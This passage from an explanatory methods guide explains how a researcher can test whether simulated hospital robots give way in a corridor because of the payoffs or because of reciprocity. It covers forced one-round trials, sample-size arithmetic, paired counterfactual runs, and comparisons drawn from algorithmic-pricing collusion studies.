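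The researcher saves the simulation at many moments just before a meeting. From each saved state, they take control of both robots, make them carry out one of the four pairs of actions, record the rewards and stop the run. Neither robot can react during the round, and no other round follows, so retaliation can't affect the payoffs.

This is the main difference from the empirical payoff matrices that Leibo and colleagues estimated, which contain the long-run payoffs of whole policies. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) also filled in its payoff matrices by playing policies against each other for whole episodes, and found stag hunts. One-round trials would help show whether such a stag hunt comes from the payoffs of a single round or from the agents' reactions later in the episode.

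Here are two results that the researcher might get for the corridor:

| Result | R | T | S | P | T − R | S − P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.9 | Harmony game |
| Second | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the first result, pushing on saves time but causes enough emergency stops to cancel the gain. In the second, pushing on yields a net gain, and the grim-trigger threshold is 0.28, the extra tit-for-tat threshold is 0.31 and the risk threshold is 0.38. δ is 0.8, above all three, so retaliation could sustain cooperation, but the researcher doesn't yet know whether either robot retaliates.

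The rewards vary from trial to trial, so the researcher needs enough trials to establish the order of the payoffs. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points in every cell. With n independent trials per cell, the standard error of T − R is 4√(2/n). To estimate the difference to within 0.4 at 95% confidence, the researcher sets 1.96 times the standard error equal to 0.4, which gives

n = 2 × (1.96 × 4 / 0.4)² ≈ 770 trials per cell.

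That is about 3,080 trials for the four cells. It is enough for the second result, where the interval for T − R runs from 0.4 to 1.2. In the first, the interval runs from −0.8 to 0, so it barely excludes a game in which pushing on makes no difference. If the true difference is −0.4, about half of all experiments of this size will produce an interval that includes zero. Other aims need different numbers of trials:

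| Aim | Trials per cell |
|---|---|
| Estimate T − R to within 0.4 | 770 |
| Estimate both T − R and S − P to within 0.4, with 95% confidence in the two together | 1,000 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 | 1,570 |
| Guarantee all eight payoffs to within 0.2, knowing only the range of the rewards | 28,800 |

The last row uses a formula from *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of methods for estimating games from simulations. The formula requires c² ln(2k/q) / (2e²) trials per cell, where c is the range of the rewards, k is the number of payoffs to estimate, e is the allowed error and q is the probability of failure. In the corridor, c is 20, k is 8 (four payoffs for each robot), e is 0.2 and q is 0.05. The result is so large because the formula has to hold even for the worst possible distribution of rewards. A similar bound in *A Generalised Method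 for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) guarantees nothing useful at 770 trials. Most researchers will accept the smaller numbers, which rely on averages of several hundred trials being roughly normally distributed.

All these figures also assume independent trials. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) gives the example of a game where the weather affects everybody's payoffs. A researcher can sample the weather first and then sample payoffs under it, as long as the weather samples are independent. Crowds of visitors would similarly affect payoffs in a hospital. Suppose the researcher takes 77 starting moments from each of ten days, and the rewards of any two trials on the same day have a correlation of 0.05. The 770 trials then give only about as much information about a cell's average as 160 independent trials.

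Running all four pairs of actions from the same saved moment can also reduce the number of runs needed, because a shared condition such as a crowded corridor lowers the reward in every cell and largely cancels out of the differences. With a correlation of 0.75 between cells, about 190 independent starting moments are enough to estimate T − R to within 0.4.

Even a precise average of T − R can hide conditions in which the robots have a reason to push on. Suppose T − R is 0.8 when the corridor is quiet and −1.6 when it is busy, and half of the meetings happen in each condition. The average is −0.4, as in the first result, but the robots still have a reason to push on when the corridor is quiet. Leibo and colleagues define their matrix for a particular starting state, which is a good reason to estimate the payoffs separately for quiet and busy periods.

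Forcing an action can also lower its payoff. Robots that nearly always give way have had little practice at pushing on, and a crude script might make them stop more often than a skilled robot would. This lowers T and P, and can make a prisoner's dilemma look like a harmony game. The researcher should therefore train some robots to get the highest payoff they can from pushing on, and use their behaviour in the forced trials.

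### Step 3: Force one push and follow the response

For this step, the researcher freezes both robots' weights. Each test runs two copies of the simulation from the same moment with the same random numbers. In one copy, the researcher forces A to push on at one meeting, then returns A to its own policy and lets both robots play on. The other copy runs undisturbed.

The undisturbed run is necessary because B sometimes pushes on even without a forced deviation. Tinoco and colleagues counted a seller as responding if it lowered its price within five steps of a forced deviation. Under the same rule, a robot that pushes on at random in 5% of meetings would be counted as retaliating after about 23% of forced deviations, since 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

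Suppose the researcher finds one of these two patterns in how often B gives way:

| Meeting after A's forced push | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed run | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Strong response | 40% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Weak response | 80% | 90% | 95% | 95% |

Both patterns show contingency, because the forced push is the only difference between the runs. The next question is whether A gained by pushing on. For simplicity, suppose A gives way at all the other meetings in both runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, pushing on at the forced meeting earns A an average of 0.95 × 3.8 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 3.655, while giving way earns 0.95 × 3.0 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 2.87, so A gains 0.785 at that meeting.

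At each later meeting, A loses R − S = 2.6 points whenever B pushes on instead of giving way. With the strong response, B's rate of giving way falls by 0.55, then 0.20, then 0.05. The discounted loss is

2.6 × (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.64 × 0.20 + 0.512 × 0.05) = 1.543.

The same method gives the other two columns of this table:

| | Prisoner's dilemma, strong response | Prisoner's dilemma, weak response | Harmony game, strong response |
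|---|---|---|---|
| Change at the forced meeting | 0.785 | 0.785 | −0.425 |
| Change at later meetings | −1.543 | −0.395 | −0.712 |
| Total | −0.758 | 0.390 | −1.137 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the strong response deters a single push but the weak one doesn't. In the harmony game, pushing on leaves A worse off even before B responds.

Pricing studies have found all the elements of this table. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a forced price cut gained 0.035 on average in the round when it was made and lost 0.208 afterwards. But in 78 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival's response was too mild to cancel the gain.

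Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained sellers with a neural-network method called soft actor-critic, which can choose any price in a range. He then froze their strategies and forced one seller at a time to undercut for a single round. By the end of training, 36% of these deviations were unprofitable. About 20% of the simulations in which deviating was profitable showed punishment, but it was too weak to deter the price cut, and further training did not strengthen it.

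Frick's figures also show why the researcher has to look at the response as well as the total. Early in training, 41% of deviations were unprofitable, although prices were still close to the competitive level. A seller that already charges nearly the best single-round price has little to gain by changing it, with or without punishment. Frick's 95% interval for the final share, 30% to 43%, treats the two sellers in each pair as independent, so it is too narrow if their results tend to agree.

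The choice of δ can reverse the conclusion. Frick's sellers learned to maximise average profit without discounting, so he had to choose a discount factor afterwards to value the deviations. He points out that more deviations become profitable as δ falls. In the corridor, at δ = 0.4, A loses only 0.664 from B's strong response and does better by pushing on. The researcher should therefore take δ from the training code where possible.

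One pair of runs isn't enough when conditions vary. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, simulated each price cut 1,000 times because demand changed randomly afterward. In the most common pricing pattern, where sellers charged the same price whatever the demand, the smallest cut lowered the seller's profit on average. But it raised profit 17% of the time when it began in low demand and 31% when it began in high demand. For the same reason, a few recordings of robots pushing on successfully would be poor evidence that B's response was too weak.

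The size and length of the forced action matter too. In one of Frick's runs, the sellers returned to high prices after a small deviation but settled near the competitive price after a large one. A test that forced only small deviations could miss this punishment. As the pricing audit showed, a response that deters one deviation may fail to deter a longer plan. When Frick repeated the price cut for five rounds, 83% of the deviations that had been unprofitable for one round were still unprofitable. A more thorough check is to let A keep learning against the frozen B.

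If B doesn't respond at all, the researcher should find out whether it is able to. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishing strategies by hand and stored them in the same kind of table their sellers used, which proved that such a table can represent retaliation. In the corridor, a robot that keeps no record of earlier meetings could retaliate only by learning, and a test with frozen weights can't detect that.

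### Step 4: Change one condition at a time

The first change is to give each robot a new partner at every meeting, with no record of past behaviour, and retrain it. Without retraining, the robots would probably keep giving way in either game, because their weights were trained under the old arrangement. The researcher also gives another group of copies the same amount of extra training with their old partners, since extra training can change behaviour by itself. If the rate of giving way falls to 20% in the first group and stays at 95% in the second, the robots' cooperation depended on meeting the same partner again.

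Lowering the robots' discount factor, which looks easier, would weaken the effect of future retaliation. It would also change the payoffs of the round, because the robots would give less weight to an on-time bonus that they receive minutes after the meeting.

The second change is to replace B with a frozen robot from another training run, which tests whether A and B's cooperation depends on a habit that only they share. Suppose A and B always pass on the left, and the new robot learned to pass on the right. A and the new robot will block each other even if both are trying to give way, and the researcher may mistake this failure of coordination for a breakdown of cooperation. Letting these two robots learn together for a short time would help to tell which it is.

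Pairing A with a partner that always gives way tests retaliation more directly. With A's weights unfrozen, A should learn to push on in the prisoner's dilemma and keep giving way in the harmony game. But A has to push on often enough to learn what reward it brings. If A does so in 1% of 10,000 meetings, it gets about 100 trials. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 4, their average over 100 trials has a standard error of 0.4, which is half of the 0.8 points that pushing on gains in the prisoner's dilemma. A could easily miss the gain, and the researcher would then mistake the prisoner's dilemma for a harmony game.

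The third change is to hide the history. Blanking the robots' record of past meetings could disrupt their behavior, because they never encountered a blank record in training. Replacing the record with one from another pair is safer. Most of the substituted records will show a partner that gave way, so even a robot that retaliates will usually behave as before. The informative result comes after retraining with the substituted records, when a robot's pushing on no longer affects what its partner does next. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation that depended on that effect should decline.

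Making several changes together would save time but leave the cause unclear, as in the language-model experiment with shuffled partners.

### Reaching a verdict

To explain why A gives way, the researcher combines A's payoffs from step 2 with B's response from step 3. To explain B's behaviour, the researcher needs B's payoffs and A's response.

| A's game | B does not respond to A's push | B responds to A's push |
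|---|---|---|
| Harmony game | The payoffs explain A's cooperation | Retaliation is present but not needed |
| Stag hunt | The payoffs explain it if A expects B to give way | Retaliation is not needed while A expects this, but may have helped to create the expectation |
| Snowdrift game | Neither explanation works against a partner that reliably gives way | Reciprocity explains it if the push loses overall |
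| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation without contingency, which needs another explanation | Reciprocity explains it if the push loses overall; otherwise the retaliation is too weak to deter |

Step 4 checks these conclusions. For example, if B retaliates but A's cooperation doesn't depend on it, A should keep giving way after retraining with a partner that never retaliates. B may have learned to retaliate earlier in training, when the payoffs were different, or it may just become more cautious after a near miss.

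B does retaliate, but weak retaliation may not be what causes the cooperation. The blue jays that Stevens and Stephens tested also responded to their partners, yet their cooperation collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma. If the robots respond just as ineffectively but still give way in 95% of meetings, something else must be sustaining their cooperation.

The other explanations to check are concern for the partner, which a shared training reward can create, and incomplete learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) gives the clearest example of cooperation without reciprocity in a prisoner's dilemma. Two Q-learners each start a round with 2 dollars, which they can keep or put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the learners split it equally. This gives T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g, so keeping the money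 always earns 2 − g more than contributing it. The learners have no memory of past moves, yet at high values of g they cooperate most of the time.

The cause is the correlation between the learners' errors described in the section on pricing. For a simplified version in which both learners start with the same estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this cooperation can't last if the share of random choices is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g). That threshold is 67% at g = 1.8 and about 10% at g = 1.1. They also prove that the problem disappears if a learner updates its estimates for both actions at the same speed. A researcher with robots of this kind could therefore change the updating rule without changing the payoffs and see whether the robots start to push on.

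### What records alone can show

Now suppose the researcher has only the robots' logs from the hospital. The researcher can do part of step 1, because the logs record who met whom and how long they took, but not the reward or the discount factor, which are in the training code.

Step 2 cannot be done reliably. If each robot independently gives way 95% of the time, both push on in only 0.25% of meetings, so recording 770 cases of mutual pushing would take about 308,000 meetings. Even then, the results could still be biased because the robots chose when to push on. If A does so mainly when B is still far away, the logged reward for pushing past a robot that gives way might average 4.5, although the same action earns 2.6 at a typical meeting. The researcher would then report a snowdrift game when the robots are actually in a harmony game.

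Step 3 has the same weakness. Crowding in the corridor affects both robots, so it may be the reason B pushes on after A does. An accident can occasionally replace the experiment. If a faulty sensor makes A push on for a day regardless of traffic, the researcher can compare B's behaviour at later meetings with its behaviour on similar days without the fault. The comparison is convincing only if the fault did not also change how B saw A.

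In step 4, the logs may include a change of partner, such as when the hospital replaces a robot, but they can't show what the robots would have learned under conditions that never occurred. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso make the same point about markets, where the data record only how the programs in one group behave with each other. A hospital that kept copies of the robots' software could still run all four steps in a simulation.
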